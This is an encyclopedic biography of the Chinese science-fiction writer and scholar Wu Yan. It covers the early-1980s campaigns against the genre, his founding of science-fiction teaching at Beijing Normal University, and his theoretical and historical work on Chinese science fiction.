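# Wu Yan: Chinese science-fiction writer, scholar and teacher

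## Becoming a science-fiction writer while the genre was under attack

Wu Yan, born in Beijing on 2 December 1962, is a Chinese science-fiction writer, scholar and teacher. He published his first story as a teenager, and in 1991 he began teaching the first Chinese-language university course on the genre. SFRA Review's *Thomas D. Clareson Award for Distinguished Service 2019* (2020) quotes the prize committee, which called him "China's leading voice in science-fiction theory and criticism". He started writing during a short boom in Chinese science fiction and was still a student when the boom collapsed.

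### Science or literature

In the early decades of the People's Republic, science fiction counted as a branch of science popularisation (*kepu*), writing that explains science to the public. Rui Kunze explains in *Displaced Fantasy* that Soviet cultural policy placed the genre in a larger category, "science belles-lettres", meant to spread scientific knowledge, and that China adopted this category along with translations of Soviet works. Most of the resulting stories were for children, and some writers already found them dull. Zhan Ling (2014), in *1980年代前期中國科幻小說的轉型*, a history of the genre's transformation in the early 1980s, quotes the novelist Xiao Jianheng's complaint that facts that were simple to convey in other forms became indigestible lumps in fiction.

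The Cultural Revolution (1966–76) ended even these. The revival began in 1976, when the children's science magazine *Shaonian Kexue* published a story by Ye Yonglie, a chemistry graduate and prolific populariser of science. The World of Chinese's *Sci Fi with Socialist Characteristics* (2014) calls the story the first Chinese science fiction in a decade and a half. In 1978 the government made science and technology central to its modernisation plans, and the genre grew quickly. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *China* puts the output of 1978–83 at nearly a thousand titles. Ye became a celebrity. His children's book about a boy reporter touring the future has an estimated circulation of three million, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ye Yonglie*.

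In August 1978 *People's Literature*, the country's most authoritative literary magazine, printed Tong Enzheng's "Death Ray on a Coral Island", an adventure story for adults about patriotic scientists and foreign weapons-makers. It taught very little science, and popular-science writers objected. Tong replied in 1979 that such fiction should convey a scientific outlook on life and need not teach particular facts. The critic Lu Bing answered in *China Youth Daily* that a story without scientific content was a body whose soul had left it.

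The quarrel over whether science fiction was "surnamed science" or "surnamed literature" ran until 1983. The answer determined who could judge a story and by what standard. Scientists could condemn an impossible gadget as an error if the genre belonged to science, but if it belonged to literature, the gadget was an invention like any other. In *又一颗充满幻想的大脑休息了*, a memorial essay for the novelist Jin Tao, Wu (2024) recalled that the leading writers wanted to leave behind both children's literature and popularisation. In Zhan's reading, the literary side was gaining ground in 1980 and 1981.

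### A reader of banned books

Nearly everything known about Wu's youth comes from Wu himself, mainly from a long interview with the journalist Yang Xujie (2009), in *亲历中国科幻 30 年*. He grew up in Beijing in the residential compound of the air force's performing-arts troupe. During the Cultural Revolution, he and other children climbed through a window into the compound's closed reference room. They found forbidden books there, including Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues under the Sea* and some Soviet science fiction. He still owned some of the books in 2009. In his acceptance speech in SFRA Review, he described the library as part of his father's workplace and added that other books came from friends' homes.

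A cousin who ran experiments at home with test tubes and a spirit lamp strengthened the same interest. Wu copied out one of Ye's popular-science books by hand. Later, at a district children's library, he found old science magazines and began to meet the people who wrote for them, including Tong Enzheng. He went to every popular-science meeting in Beijing that he could and asked the speakers for their addresses. He said some people found this irritating in a schoolboy.

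Ye read Wu's early attempts. The first that Wu showed him was a story about breeding plants with radiation, which a publisher had returned. Ye told him that it was "a problem" to present radioactivity as something bad. Although the popularisers would soon make Ye their chief target, even he assumed that a story should show science in a good light. Neither of them knew much about science fiction abroad. When Wu asked whether America had any, Ye answered that it had Isaac Asimov, but that he only wrote popular science.

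Ye also wrote an article about Chinese science fiction for foreign readers, in which he called Wu the country's youngest science-fiction author. Wu reported his friend's compliment some thirty years later, and nobody seems to have checked the claim. Wu believed it made him visible enough to attack.

The date of his first published story, "Iceberg Adventure", is uncertain. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wu Yan* places it in *Shaonian Kexue* in 1978, when he "was only 16". But Wu turned sixteen in December 1978, so both details can be correct only if the story appeared in the last weeks of that year. Wu himself dates his first book review to 1978 and his first story to 1979. His date is the better one unless a copy of the issue shows otherwise. The biography in SFRA Review gives 1978 as the year he started writing, which may be the source of the earlier date.

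### The newspaper column and the campaign

Wu told Yang how the attack began. *China Youth Daily* opened a column of short comments on popular science. The first few pieces were unremarkable, and Wu had heard that the editors ran them as preparation. The paper then ran a long article by Zhen Shuonan, who argued that a dinosaur story by Ye showed no understanding of science, was therefore ideologically unsound, and amounted to pseudoscience. Ye replied, Zhen wrote again, and Ye went silent. Wu learned afterwards that the paper had stopped publishing Ye.

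A July 1979 article that Kunze found in the same newspaper supports this part of the story. It accused Ye's "The Miracle on the Highest Mountain of the World" of spreading scientific falsehoods, and is probably the piece Wu had in mind, or one from the same exchange.

In a newspaper article, a critic also attacked Wu's story "Abyss of Gravitational Waves". As Wu remembered it, the critic wrote that this middle-school pupil had something wrong with his thinking, that he had turned a scientist into a madman, and that the press should stop promoting him. Wu suspected that the real target was You Yi, an established writer from Dalian whose commentary had appeared in front of the story. You Yi published a rebuttal, and the paper replied with another article saying, in effect, that the boy was wrong and critics had every right to point it out.

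Zhan's history helps explain why one mad scientist mattered so much. After 1976 the leadership staked national recovery on science, and belief that scientific progress brings social progress became a test of political loyalty. When Ye published "Reap As You Have Sown" (1981), in which a clone murders the man he was copied from, critics in *China Youth Daily* asked what future humanity could have if science led there, and one accused the story of abandoning Marxism. Kunze describes the same shift, with critics arguing over accuracy up to about 1980 and over what writers were allowed to imagine from about 1981. The complaint against Wu is of the later kind, and his story dates from that later period, whether it appeared in 1981, as his biography says, or in 1982, as Zhan says. Zhan lists the story among the thrillers that newcomers wrote in imitation of Ye's detective stories.

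Still, the only evidence for the attack on Wu is his own account. Zhan cites ten *China Youth Daily* articles from 1979 to 1982 but connects none of them with Wu. His account is detailed and plausible, and a search of the newspaper could confirm it.

Wu and Kunze disagree about what the critics were attacking. Kunze argues that they attacked the genre as a whole rather than particular works or authors. Wu remembered a series of attacks on individuals, first Ye, then himself, then Tong, and finally Zheng Wenguang, the astronomer and novelist who later became his collaborator. The evidence favours Wu in Ye's case, at least. Zhan cites at least three articles against "Reap As You Have Sown" in the spring and early summer of 1982, and twelve writers, including Tong, signed a public letter in its defence. Kunze's description may better suit the low-quality, formulaic stories in provincial magazines,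 whose authors were too obscure to attract reviews of their own. Wu's account leaves out Kunze's finding that the better-known authors helped push these stories out of the genre while they pleaded for tolerance.

Wu said that Zheng became paralysed shortly after reading an attack on one of his own stories. Zhan dates the stroke to April 1983, before the political campaign, and nobody can show that the article caused it. Wu was at university by then. One day in class he saw Zheng's wife beckoning to him through a gap in the door. A writers' organisation was arranging a mediation meeting, both sides had to bring evidence, and she knew that Wu kept newspaper cuttings. He went home to fetch them.

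Wu had only rumours about the motives. According to Tong, Ye had once remarked that the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's estimates of grain yields during the Great Leap Forward were bold enough to count as science fiction, and people eager to please Qian then attacked Ye. Others blamed envy, but Wu told Yang that nobody really knew.

The campaign against spiritual pollution began in October 1983, when the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted the phrase. Its first targets were Marxist theorists who had written about humanism and alienation under socialism. Wu said that science fiction was not a target at first, and Zhan's chronology supports this. People responsible for the genre brought it into the campaign. In October and November, the national association of popular-science writers held two meetings at which senior figures condemned science fiction.

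On 5 November the *People's Daily* (Renmin Ribao), the Party's main newspaper, joined the criticism with *Elimination of Spiritual Pollution from Works of Science Fiction Discussed* (1983), by the contributor Shi Tong. Shi praised good science fiction but objected to plots such as robbers wearing clothes that made them invisible, a human brain in an ape's body, and "mad scientists" building weapons under the sea or on desert islands. Shi added that a very small number of novels showed bad political tendencies. The article named no authors, though Ye had published a story called "Mysterious Clothes" in 1979. Wu remembered critics faulting his own story for its mad scientist.

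Wu recalled that the publishing authorities then barred science and technology presses from issuing science fiction, and that after 1984 no publisher in the country would accept it. He also repeated hearsay that somebody had sent the authorities a letter of denunciation with a blacklist. Zhan confirms the collapse and adds other causes. Zheng was ill, and Ye, Tong and others had turned to different work. In December 1984 the State Council told periodicals to start covering their own costs, which forced several magazines that the campaign had weakened to close. Two outlets for science fiction remained in 1985 and one in 1986.

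The halt was not quite total. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists a sequel to Ye's famous children's book from a Shanghai publisher in 1984. It attributes his relative safety partly to his sponsors in the Ministry of Public Security, who had commissioned his detective stories.

Wu took part in these events and was a friend of the victims, which is a reason for some caution about his account. He was fairly open about this. He told Yang that some stories of the boom had been very poor, though not in the political sense their critics meant. He also said that the other side might tell the story differently, and that he would like to hear it if so. He did not want anybody punished, but he rejected the suggestion that everyone should now laugh it off, because that would imply the attackers had been right. He later built a theory of the genre's relation to science partly on these events.

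### Psychology, and years without fiction

Ye and the other older writers had told Wu that a science-fiction writer must study science at university but can learn literature alone. He therefore put physics first on his application. He did not pass the entrance examination, failing chemistry and foreign languages. His parents were upset, and people who already disliked the precocious author noticed. Ye told him every time they met that he still had to go to university.

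After a year of revision he won a place to study psychology at Beijing Normal University (BNU), though an official had to intervene with the city's admissions office on his behalf. The older writers' advice explains why he wanted to study a science, but he did not explain to Yang, even when asked, how his choice changed from physics to psychology. He was lucky in his university, because when the campaign came, his department considered his science fiction none of its business.

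Wu then found that he could not write. He published one piece as a student, which won a prize, but he thought it was bad and said the genre had sunk so low that prizes were easy to win. He began working at BNU in 1986 and did not start writing stories again until around 1990. He explained that he had been a daydreamer as a boy, that experience had made him give up his daydreams, and that his imagination was freer once he understood reality. That may well be true, but a young writer in 1986 also had only one specialist magazine to send his work to, which alone could explain much of the gap.

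### The fiction

A Beijing children's publisher released his first collection, *Last Case of the Interstellar Police*, in 1991, twelve years after the date he gives for his first story. In the same period he wrote short pieces for a children's science magazine, such as "The Mysterious Cinema", and built each around a small moment of feeling.

*Spiritual Exploration* followed in 1994. The word *xinling* in its Chinese title can mean mind as well as spirit, which fits Wu's background as a psychologist. The biography in SFRA Review calls the book a novel by Wu. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists it as a collection co-written with Zheng Wenguang, and describes their joint work as children's stories for popularising science. If that is right, eleven years after his stroke Zheng had returned, with his younger friend, to the kind of writing that the novelists of the boom had tried to escape.

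*The Sixth Day of Life and Death* is the book whose plot is best recorded, though only in a sentence. It concerns computer crime around China's first crewed spaceflight, which in reality took place in 2003. Wu's biography dates the novel to 1994. The Encyclopedia gives 1996, names a children's publisher in Nanjing, and calls the book his first novel. The later date is more convincing because it comes with a named publisher, and the biography, which gives 1994 for two books in a row, may have repeated a year by mistake.

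"Mouse Pad" (2001) is the most widely translated of Wu's later short stories. Liberati and Wu (2022) mention translations into many languages in *Science Fiction Literature and Its Role in Society, Research, and Academia*. "Print a New World" appeared in 2013. Reference works give little more than the title and date of either story, and critics have written far more about Wu's scholarship than about his fiction.

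In 2009 he told Yang that he had written no fiction for several years and wanted to write for teenagers again. He thought they were the genre's real readers and that hardly anyone was writing for them. In 2020 Anhui Children's Press published his 254-page children's novel *China Orbit*. Its Chinese title ends in *hao*, the suffix for names of ships and spacecraft, so he seems to have returned to the subject of his first novel.

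In 2009 Yang credited Wu with a National Book Award, a national prize for popular science, the Galaxy Award associated with the magazine *Science Fiction World*, and a "Five Ones" prize, a state award for cultural works. The list in Liberati and Wu also includes the Galaxy Award and the "Five Ones" prize, and adds the National Outstanding Children's Literature Award, the Bing Xin prize and the Chinese Nebula, a prize for science fiction written in Chinese and distinct from the American Nebula. Neither list includes the titles of the winning works. If Yang's list was complete, Wu won the additional prizes after 2009, and *China Orbit* would be the obvious candidate for the children's literature award.

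## Making science fiction a university subject in Beijing

By 1991 Wu had worked at BNU for five years, teaching organisational psychology, the study of how people behave in institutions. That year the university encouraged its staff to offer new electives open to students from every department, and Wu wondered whether he could teach one on science fiction.

Wu wanted a senior scholar to head the course. As he told Yang Xujie in 2009, a woman in his department's reference room was married to Wang Furen, a professor who studied Lu Xun, the most revered writer of modern Chinese literature. Wu asked Wang to lend his name. Wang was a good fit because Lu Xun had championed science fiction, arguing in 1903 that it could transform the Chinese people (Guo 2021, *Science Fiction Education in China*). Wu did not give this as his reason, though, and may simply have asked the most eminent literary scholar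 he could reach.

They opened "Science Fiction Review and Research" together. In the first lecture, Wang argued that Chinese history had offered no literary soil for science fiction. Wu said he found it very stimulating.

Wu recalls that more than 130 students chose the course the first time, and more than 600 at its peak. The first students enrolled only eight years after the campaign against spiritual pollution, and Wu believed the attacks had left readers across the country thinking of science fiction as something bad.

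Wu had no Chinese textbook to teach from, so he compiled a volume of reference materials and had it printed in 1991 without a publisher. The course also led to two later textbooks, which he wrote with Lü Yingzhong from Taiwan. In 1994, as a visiting scholar at Wright State University in Ohio, he attended the annual conference of the Science Fiction Research Association (SFRA). At a panel on teaching the genre, the host asked everyone to share a syllabus. Wu recalled in SFRA Review that he handed in his own and received dozens in return.

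Wu said the course ran for ten years and ended in 2001 because he was going abroad, though his stay in Ohio suggests there may have been a gap in the middle. Guo describes steady progress from an undergraduate course in 1991 to master's students in 2003 and doctoral students in 2015. These dates are right, but Guo leaves out that the original course ended two years before the first master's students arrived.

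The elective did little for Wu's career. He says in Liberati and Wu that he taught it in his spare time, "as a hobby". The size of the classes encouraged him to start writing articles about science fiction, but prestigious journals were reluctant to publish them.

### Two writers from one class

Wu's best example of what the course could do is two classmates, Yang Peng and Xing He. Editors were asking Wu for stories, so he invited everyone in the class to write one, but only these two did. Wu said that he revised each one's first story more than eight times, which no lecturer could have done for 130 students. Ye Yonglie had given Wu similar help, though with much less work.

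Both became writers. Xing He is now a professional author with the Beijing Writers' Association, has published more than twenty novels, and chairs the science-literature committee of the China Science Writers' Association. In *欢乐青春30年* (Xing He, 2025), a newspaper column of cheerful reminiscences, he mentions that he marked thirty years in the profession with an essay in February 2022. That puts his start at about 1992, which fits Wu's account. The 2022 essay is about how he came to write his first science-fiction story, so it would be the place to check the eight revisions.

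The column also shows that Wu's classroom was only one of the places where Beijing's new writers met. Xing He gives a fellow enthusiast, Luo Hongbin, much of the credit for bringing them together. Luo tracked down the writers Ling Chen and Su Xuejun by letter. Xing He drew some of his material from computer games, and the shooting game *Doom* inspired "Duel on the Network", the story that made his name.

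Xing He later taught at BNU. He gives no dates, so he may have been helping with Wu's course or teaching after it ended. He always lectured without notes and covered the blackboard with authors' birth dates and the years of their books. Two students, Guo Kai and Su Zhan, came to hear him every year from their first to their fourth. Su, who has a first degree in physics and a doctorate in philosophy, now teaches at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Guo, Su's postgraduate courses there include one on science fiction and science and another on writing fiction and popular science. Every year Su invites Xing He to talk to his students about writing.

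### Whether the course was the first

The SFRA committee that honoured Wu in 2020 called him the first scholar in China to introduce university courses in science fiction. In his acceptance speech, Wu made the narrower claim that his was the first university-level course "in Chinese".

He had good reason to add those two words. Guo reports that Philip Smith, from the University of Pittsburgh, taught science fiction in English at the Shanghai Foreign Language Institute in 1979, and that his brief stay aroused interest in how to teach the genre. Smith confirms in his *Curriculum Vitae* that he was a visiting professor of English there in 1979–80. He also lists a talk on American science fiction to the Shanghai Science Writers' Association in July 1980 and two papers on teaching the genre in China, one titled "Success and Limitations of Some SF Taught in China". He gave both papers at the SFRA's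 annual meeting in Denver in June 1981. The society had therefore heard about science-fiction teaching in Shanghai nearly four decades before its committee credited Wu with introducing it.

It is less clear whether Smith taught a whole course on the genre or assigned some science fiction in a course on English. The words "some SF" in his title fit either. Guo counts Smith's teaching as an early attempt and 1991 as the real starting point. This seems fair, since Smith was a visitor and Guo records nothing permanent that followed at the institute.

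Science-fiction teaching in Taiwan and Hong Kong raises a bigger doubt about Wu's claim. Guo credits Lü Yingzhong and several others with founding a tradition of it in Taiwan, and names another group in Hong Kong, but dates none of their courses. If any of them taught in Chinese before 1991, Wu's course was first only in mainland China, where the evidence supports his claim.

### A degree track, by way of children's literature

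An elective could not produce specialists, so Wu needed graduate students. As a psychologist, however, he could not admit students to study literature. A solution came in 2003, when Wang Quangen, a professor in BNU's School of Chinese Language and Literature, telephoned Wu and proposed making science fiction one of the school's specialisms within modern and contemporary Chinese literature.

Wu told Liberati that a professor of children's literature had become vice-chair of the department and wanted his help in building a centre for the field. The professor was almost certainly Wang Quangen. Wu agreed once he saw that science fiction could develop inside the centre. Children's literature was growing, and he did not much care which field science fiction came under. The leading writers of the early 1980s had struggled to separate science fiction from children's literature. Twenty years later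 it entered the graduate school through children's literature, because a scholar in that field was willing to share his department.

Yang Xujie called the result China's first master's programme in science fiction. Wu's Chinese term, *fangxiang*, means a direction or track within an existing discipline. His students specialised in science fiction, but they applied to study modern and contemporary Chinese literature and had to meet that field's standards. English accounts that describe "MA and PhD programs" make the arrangement sound more independent than it was.

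The track took three students in its first year and two a year after that. Applicants needed a solid grounding in modern Chinese literature to pass the entrance examination, which made it hard for science graduates to get in. One year an applicant from Tsinghua, China's leading university for engineering, fell one point short, and Wu could do nothing about it. By 2009 Wu was saying that few real science-fiction fans got through.

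This was especially awkward for Wu, who had taken the older writers' advice to study a science and teach himself literature. Anyone who did the same in 2003 would probably have failed the examination for his track. The rule had a reasonable purpose, since the degree was in literature and graduates would have to compete with other literary scholars for jobs. But it shut out many of the readers who had made the elective popular, and two places a year left little room for exceptions.

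### Two jobs at once

In 2009 Wu was an associate professor in BNU's Faculty of Education and held only a part-time post in the literature school. He still mainly taught psychology in the school of education management, and the books he had written or edited included *Leadership Psychology* and a textbook on the foundations of education management. When Yang Xujie asked how he balanced the two roles, he answered that doing both at once splits a person.

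He had just found a partial remedy by moving that term to the university's institute for curriculum and teaching to work on science education. He explained that once he had finished his remaining management courses, he could treat science fiction as literature in one post and as science education in the other.

The move took him back towards the idea that science fiction should serve science, which the writers of his youth had opposed. Wu thought he could avoid the old problems by using stories to make children curious, without judging the stories right or wrong. His favourite example was the astronomer Carl Sagan, who loved fiction about Mars as a boy, then turned to popular-science books and discovered that the novels had got a great deal wrong, but never held it against them.

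Wu also described a foreign experiment in which children read a science-fiction text and a popular-science text, then took tests immediately afterwards and two months later. He said the children learned more from the popular-science text at first, but the story had a more lasting effect on their interest in science. He named neither the researchers nor the country, so the result is hard to assess. He was designing similar studies.

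Meanwhile, his students were recording an oral history of Chinese science fiction under his direction. It was a sensible project for a very small group, because many writers from the boom were still alive and much of what had happened to them had not been written down.

The students also met people whom most literature students would not. In 2011 Wu took Mark Harrison, an Australian scholar who studied ideas about China's future, to dinner at a Sichuanese restaurant. One of the guests described the dinner in *站在新起點上的「中托邦」*, published in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (2022). The other guests included two people from a publishing house, several writers, Xing He's old student Guo Kai, and Wang Yuanyuan, a graduate student in science fiction.

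### Doctorates, and where the students went

Wu began supervising doctoral students in science fiction in 2015, the year his biography in SFRA Review gives for the start of the university's PhD programme. Neither Guo nor the biography names a student or a dissertation, so the programme's results are much less well documented than its start date. Wu left for Shenzhen in 2017, when the first students had been doing their research for about two years at most.

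BNU had already awarded a doctorate for work on the genre, to Ren Dongmei, who completed a dissertation in 2013 on how "social fantasy" novels pictured China from the last years of the Qing dynasty to 1949. Science fiction became a recognised doctoral specialism only in 2015, with Wu as its supervisor. Ren (2021), in *Chinese Science Fiction of the Republican Era, 1912-1949*, explains that even senior researchers thought the genre had almost died out in those decades, because they knew of only about seven works. By searching old magazines, she raised the number to roughly a hundred. Her discoveries seem to conflict with Wang Furen's opening lecture of 1991, though he may have had older literature in mind.

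Ren does not name her supervisor, but she later wrote the chapter on the Republican period for Wu's history of Chinese science fiction. In 2021 she was an associate research fellow at the Taiwan Institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and was still publishing on science fiction. She complained that hardly anybody else was doing research in the Republican archives.

Jia Liyuan, who writes fiction under the name Fei Dao, has the clearest academic career of the group. According to his Tsinghua University faculty profile, *Jia Liyuan*, he graduated from BNU in environmental engineering in 2006, entered its literature school the following year and took his master's degree in 2010, so at least one engineering graduate passed the entrance examination. The profile does not name his supervisor, but the school, dates and subject suggest that he was on Wu's track, and Jia lists Wu's history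 among his research projects. He went to Tsinghua for his doctorate and returned to BNU as a postdoctoral researcher in 2015. He has been an associate professor at Tsinghua since 2017 and teaches science-fiction writing there. Peking University Press published his study of late Qing science fiction in 2021.

BNU also continued to teach science fiction after Wu left. Guo's 2021 survey lists a course there by Xiao Han on science-fiction films, one of scores of science-fiction courses at Chinese universities by then.

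It is harder to say how much of this growth came from Wu's programme. Wang Yiping (2021), in *The Development of Science Fiction Studies in 21st-Century China*, searched CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, and found about 990 master's and doctoral theses on science fiction. BNU was not among the five universities with the most, which were Shandong Normal, Central China Normal, East China Normal, Shanghai Normal and Southwest. If Wu's track kept admitting two master's students a year until he left, it took in about thirty people, or about 3 per cent of that total. The ranking is only a rough guide, since CNKI includes only the theses that universities deposit, but most young Chinese scholars of science fiction clearly trained elsewhere. Many came from foreign-language departments and wrote about translation.

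Even so, Wang Yiping calls Wu's teams at BNU and in Shenzhen the "backbone" of the field. Wang works at Sichuan University, outside both teams, which gives the judgement some weight. It is also compatible with the thesis count, because someone can write one thesis on *The Three-Body Problem*, Liu Cixin's internationally successful novel, and never return to the genre, whereas Jia and Ren kept working on it. *The History and Reality of Chinese Science Fiction Studies* (Jiang 2021) also treats Wu as the leading example of a new kind of researcher, academically trained and openly a fan, but Jiang had just edited a book with Wu.

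Other scholars started out in student clubs. Xing He remembers that Li Guangyi, who now teaches science fiction at Chongqing University, was president of Peking University's science-fiction association in about 2003. That year Xing He helped judge a writing competition for university students, in which Xia Jia won a prize. She went on to teach the history of Chinese science fiction at Xi'an Jiaotong University under her real name, Wang Yao.

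## Giving Chinese science fiction a theory and a history

Wu told Yang in 2009 that he did theoretical research purely out of duty. He still thought of himself as a fan, not an author or a researcher, but somebody had to do the work so that others could build on it. He said he had spent those years seeking legitimacy for science fiction. Officials had classified the genre as popular science and then stopped nearly all publication of it, so he wanted to be able to explain why it deserved to exist.

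### Science as the final judge

Wu distinguishes popular science from science fiction by whether the science or the story takes priority when they conflict. In popular science, he told Yang, the science comes first, and both the work and its writer serve it. Science-fiction writers follow the rules of literature, and science is only part of their material. By that standard, Qian Xuesen's complaint about an impossible sodium-powered submarine in a Verne novel, which Wu recalled in the same interview, was irrelevant.

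Wu thought that writers who saw themselves as literary authors were bound to leave popular science. He called the movement of the early 1980s their first "break-out" from it. The break-out failed, and Wu said the best people left. Xiao Jianheng, who had complained about indigestible facts in fiction, took up share trading. The second break-out came from later advocates of "scientific culture", who opposed scientism, the belief that science has authority over every question.

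Wu explained the political side in his introduction to Science Fiction Studies' *Special Issue on Chinese Science Fiction* (2013). Marxism counted in China as the only correct science, so a critic who called a story pseudoscience was also calling it anti-Marxist. Soviet theory had also required writers to show how a scientific mind imagines new technology and to describe a communist future free of class struggle. Wu observed that Chinese writers had no idea what real scientists were thinking and did not know how to create drama without complicated relations between people.

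The break-out was probably less complete than Wu's account suggests, because the writers of the boom seem to have been redefining their relationship with science as much as escaping from it. Jiang finds that they put much of their effort into widening the meaning of "science" to include scientific culture, spirit and method, as in Tong Enzheng's "scientific outlook on life". Another proposal was to judge each story by both its scientific idea and its literary idea, which Jiang describes as an attempt to settle the genre's place in the regulatory system.

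Zhan also argues that in turning to literature, science fiction gained a humanist outlook but lost some of its own character and imagination by following the intellectual trends of the day. In her account, the fiction became more artistic after the campaign of 1983, but its imagination narrowed.

Wu told Yang that by present standards the views of Tong and the others in the movement were too conservative and in places one-sided. He said that science fiction is literature but does have a relationship with science, and that fiction that stays close to science is valid and deserves support too.

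### Two lineages

Wu had found in his research that theories of the genre varied widely around the world. Some treated it as science education and others as a means of cultural renewal. He told Yang that China had a founder for each view, Lu Xun for the first and Liang Qichao for the second, and that the two men thought completely differently.

Lu Xun translated Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* in 1903 and recommended such fiction in his preface as a way to spread Western science. Wu named Gu Junzheng, Zheng Wenguang and, today, Liu Cixin as Lu Xun's successors. Gu published three stories of "hard", technically minded science fiction in 1940, and Zheng called on writers in the 1950s to keep ahead of science.

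After an attempt at constitutional reform from above failed, the political reformer Liang Qichao turned to reform from below, and in 1902 he founded the magazine *New Fiction*, where he began a novel set in a future China. Wu sees Lao She, then Jin Tao, and today Han Song as Liang's successors. Lao She wrote the Martian dystopia *Cat Country* (1932), and Jin Tao's "Moonlight Island" (1980) expressed a fear that the Cultural Revolution might return. Wu describes Han Song's novels as full of satirical political critique.

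Wu could use the first lineage to explain why serious Chinese writers kept returning to science, and the second to explain why others used the genre to criticise society. Both lineages began decades before the People's Republic adopted its Soviet categories. If Wu is right, neither side in the quarrel of the early 1980s represented the only authentic tradition.

Some critics place the writers differently. In the 2013 special issue, Jia Liyuan, the BNU graduate who now teaches at Tsinghua, argued that Han Song goes beyond Lu Xun's critique of the Chinese national character and inherits the enlightenment spirit of the May Fourth cultural movement of the 1910s and 1920s. This connects Han Song to Lu Xun, the founder of the other line. The Harvard professor David Der-wei Wang also reads the two together in *「懸想」與「神思」* (2020). He uses two terms for imagination from Lu Xun's essays to describe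 writing that explores what lies beyond reason.

Jia and David Wang were writing about Han Song and did not set out to test Wu's scheme. Part of the disagreement may also come from the choice of evidence. Wu was thinking of the young Lu Xun who translated Verne, and Jia of the later critic of national character. But even the early Lu Xun was more than a populariser. David Wang draws on one of his early essays, about the history of science, and Jiang quotes the young Lu Xun's own formula for the genre, which joins science with human feeling.

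Zheng does not fit neatly into one lineage either. In the notes to his 2013 introduction, Wu cites Zheng once for his Soviet-influenced theory of the 1950s and again, beside Jin Tao, among the writers of the 1980s who wanted the genre to deal with society and politics. The two lineages work better as names for two purposes, which one writer could serve at different times, than as lines of descent. Wu himself was less strict about them by then, calling Han Song and Liu Cixin worthy successors to Liang and Lu Xun without saying who followed whom.

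### The research project

Wu developed these ideas while running a project on "science-fiction literary theory and the building of a disciplinary system", funded by the National Social Science Fund, the state's main source of research grants in the humanities and social sciences. According to his chronology in Science Fiction Studies, the fund awarded its first grant for science-fiction research in 2004. In 2009 he told Yang that his was still the only science-fiction project the fund supported.

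Wu planned fifteen books, followed by a journal to bring researchers together. By his account, the grant had produced more than a dozen critical studies by 2013, though he did not list the titles. A 2008 volume carries the project's name. Jiang writes that for a long time Wu's papers, textbooks and translations made up most of the influential work in the field.

Wu's team later studied science fiction and national innovation. Wu told Liberati that they collected examples from abroad, including the American space agency NASA and the defence research agency DARPA, to show what effects the genre could have. He called this a theoretical way of separating science fiction further from science communication. This approach freed the genre from having to teach facts, but it also gave officials a new practical reason to value science fiction, which is hard to reconcile with Wu's argument that the genre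 belongs to literature.

### Legitimacy from the margins

*Science Fiction Literature Outline* (2011) is Wu's main work of theory. He had thought about some of its contents for years, but told the critic Li Zhaoxin that the writing took six months. In a note to his 2013 introduction, Wu summarized the book's argument that science-fiction writers and readers are marginal figures in a post-industrial, technological age, and that the genre's legitimacy comes from that position. He called the genre a literature of "Shouting on the Edge" and thought the same was probably true of science fiction throughout the "third world".

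Li's (2012) review of the book, *为了前进而放置的里程碑*, explains how Wu reached this conclusion. He started with the work of the American critic M. H. Abrams, who sorted theories of art by whether they centre on the work, its maker, its audience or the world. Wu used this to compare methods of studying science fiction, and chose to study the genre as a field of power, looking at who has authority over whom. He then argued that science fiction grew out of discontent with modernisation. He divided its writers into four "clusters" by how they responded to social change, and tested the division by comparing the clusters' understanding of the world, attitudes, actions and literary forms.

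Li called the book a milestone that nobody studying Chinese science fiction could ignore, and said Wu had paid more attention to method than any earlier scholar on the mainland. He also had several objections:

- Wu did not explain how he had chosen the four clusters, so readers could not tell whether they were representative or how they related to modernity. Li thought three groups would do: bystanders, advocates and critics of modernisation.
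- Li preferred to define the genre by its experimental character, which he traced to the rise of the scientific method. He feared that a study of social groups would hide the features of the texts.
- Wu left out film, television and the internet, although science fiction had long since spread beyond books.
- Wu described the genre as containing knowledge from beyond the current boundary of what people know. Li answered that most of it was "pseudo-knowledge", either already disproved or impossible to disprove, and that critics should stop judging stories by their usefulness to science.

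Li did not think his second objection proved Wu wrong, since the best approach depends on the question. Wu wanted to know why a despised genre deserved respect, and studying power makes sense for that purpose. But books written and read by marginal people are not necessarily good, and the theory offers little help in telling a good story from a bad one.

Wu, Yao and Chu opened *Chinese Science Fiction in the Global Context* (2021), a symposium in SFRA Review, by noting that the yearly output of China's science-fiction industry had reached 45.6 billion yuan in 2019. If science fiction's legitimacy comes from the margins, Wu would also have to explain what happens to that legitimacy once the genre is a large industry.

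Other scholars in the symposium were cautious about the progress of Chinese theory. Zhan complained that critics still mostly relied on Darko Suvin, who defined science fiction by how it makes the familiar world strange, and on the Marxist critic Fredric Jameson. Wang Yiping, who had praised Wu's teams, wrote that Chinese scholars had produced nothing as iconic as the work of Jameson or Raymond Williams. Neither singled out Wu's books, but these judgements apply to them too.

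In 2020 Wu collected forty papers spanning forty years in *Meditations on Chinese Science Fiction Literature*. Shanky Chandra, reviewing it for the Harvard-Yenching Institute, praises its clear style and says that even newcomers can read it easily. Several of the review's warmest passages come from a forthcoming review by Zhou Rongrong, which Chandra credits in the footnotes, so the two reviews are not independent praise.

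### Writing the history

Others had traced the genre's past before Wu. Jiang credits Ye Yonglie and overseas scholars such as Takeda Masaya of Japan with finding old texts and dating the start of Chinese science fiction to 1904, the year of *Tales of the Moon Colony*. Wu's own chronology of 2013 begins in 1901, with a translation of Verne by Liang Qichao. In 2021 Jiang still complained that nobody had properly sorted out the history.

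In 2022 Peking University Press published *20 shi ji Zhongguo ke huan xiao shuo shi* (in English, *The History of Chinese Science Fiction in the 20th Century*), which Wu edited. It appeared in a humanities series from SUSTech, the Shenzhen university he had joined in 2017. The Chinese title limits it to fiction. At 235 pages, it is short for a subject that runs from the last years of the Qing dynasty to the new writers of the 1990s.

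Ren, who wrote the chapter on the Republican period, had found forgotten stories in popular-science journals and in magazines of the "Mandarin Ducks and Butterflies" school, a popular style of entertainment fiction. Two of her longer finds are *Lunar Travel Notes* (1941) and *After a Millennium* (1943). Ren warned in 2021 that the surviving records were very poor and that her list still needed checking and selection. Wu had already written in 2013 that researchers were still finding new texts from the Republican period and that current findings might soon be out of date.

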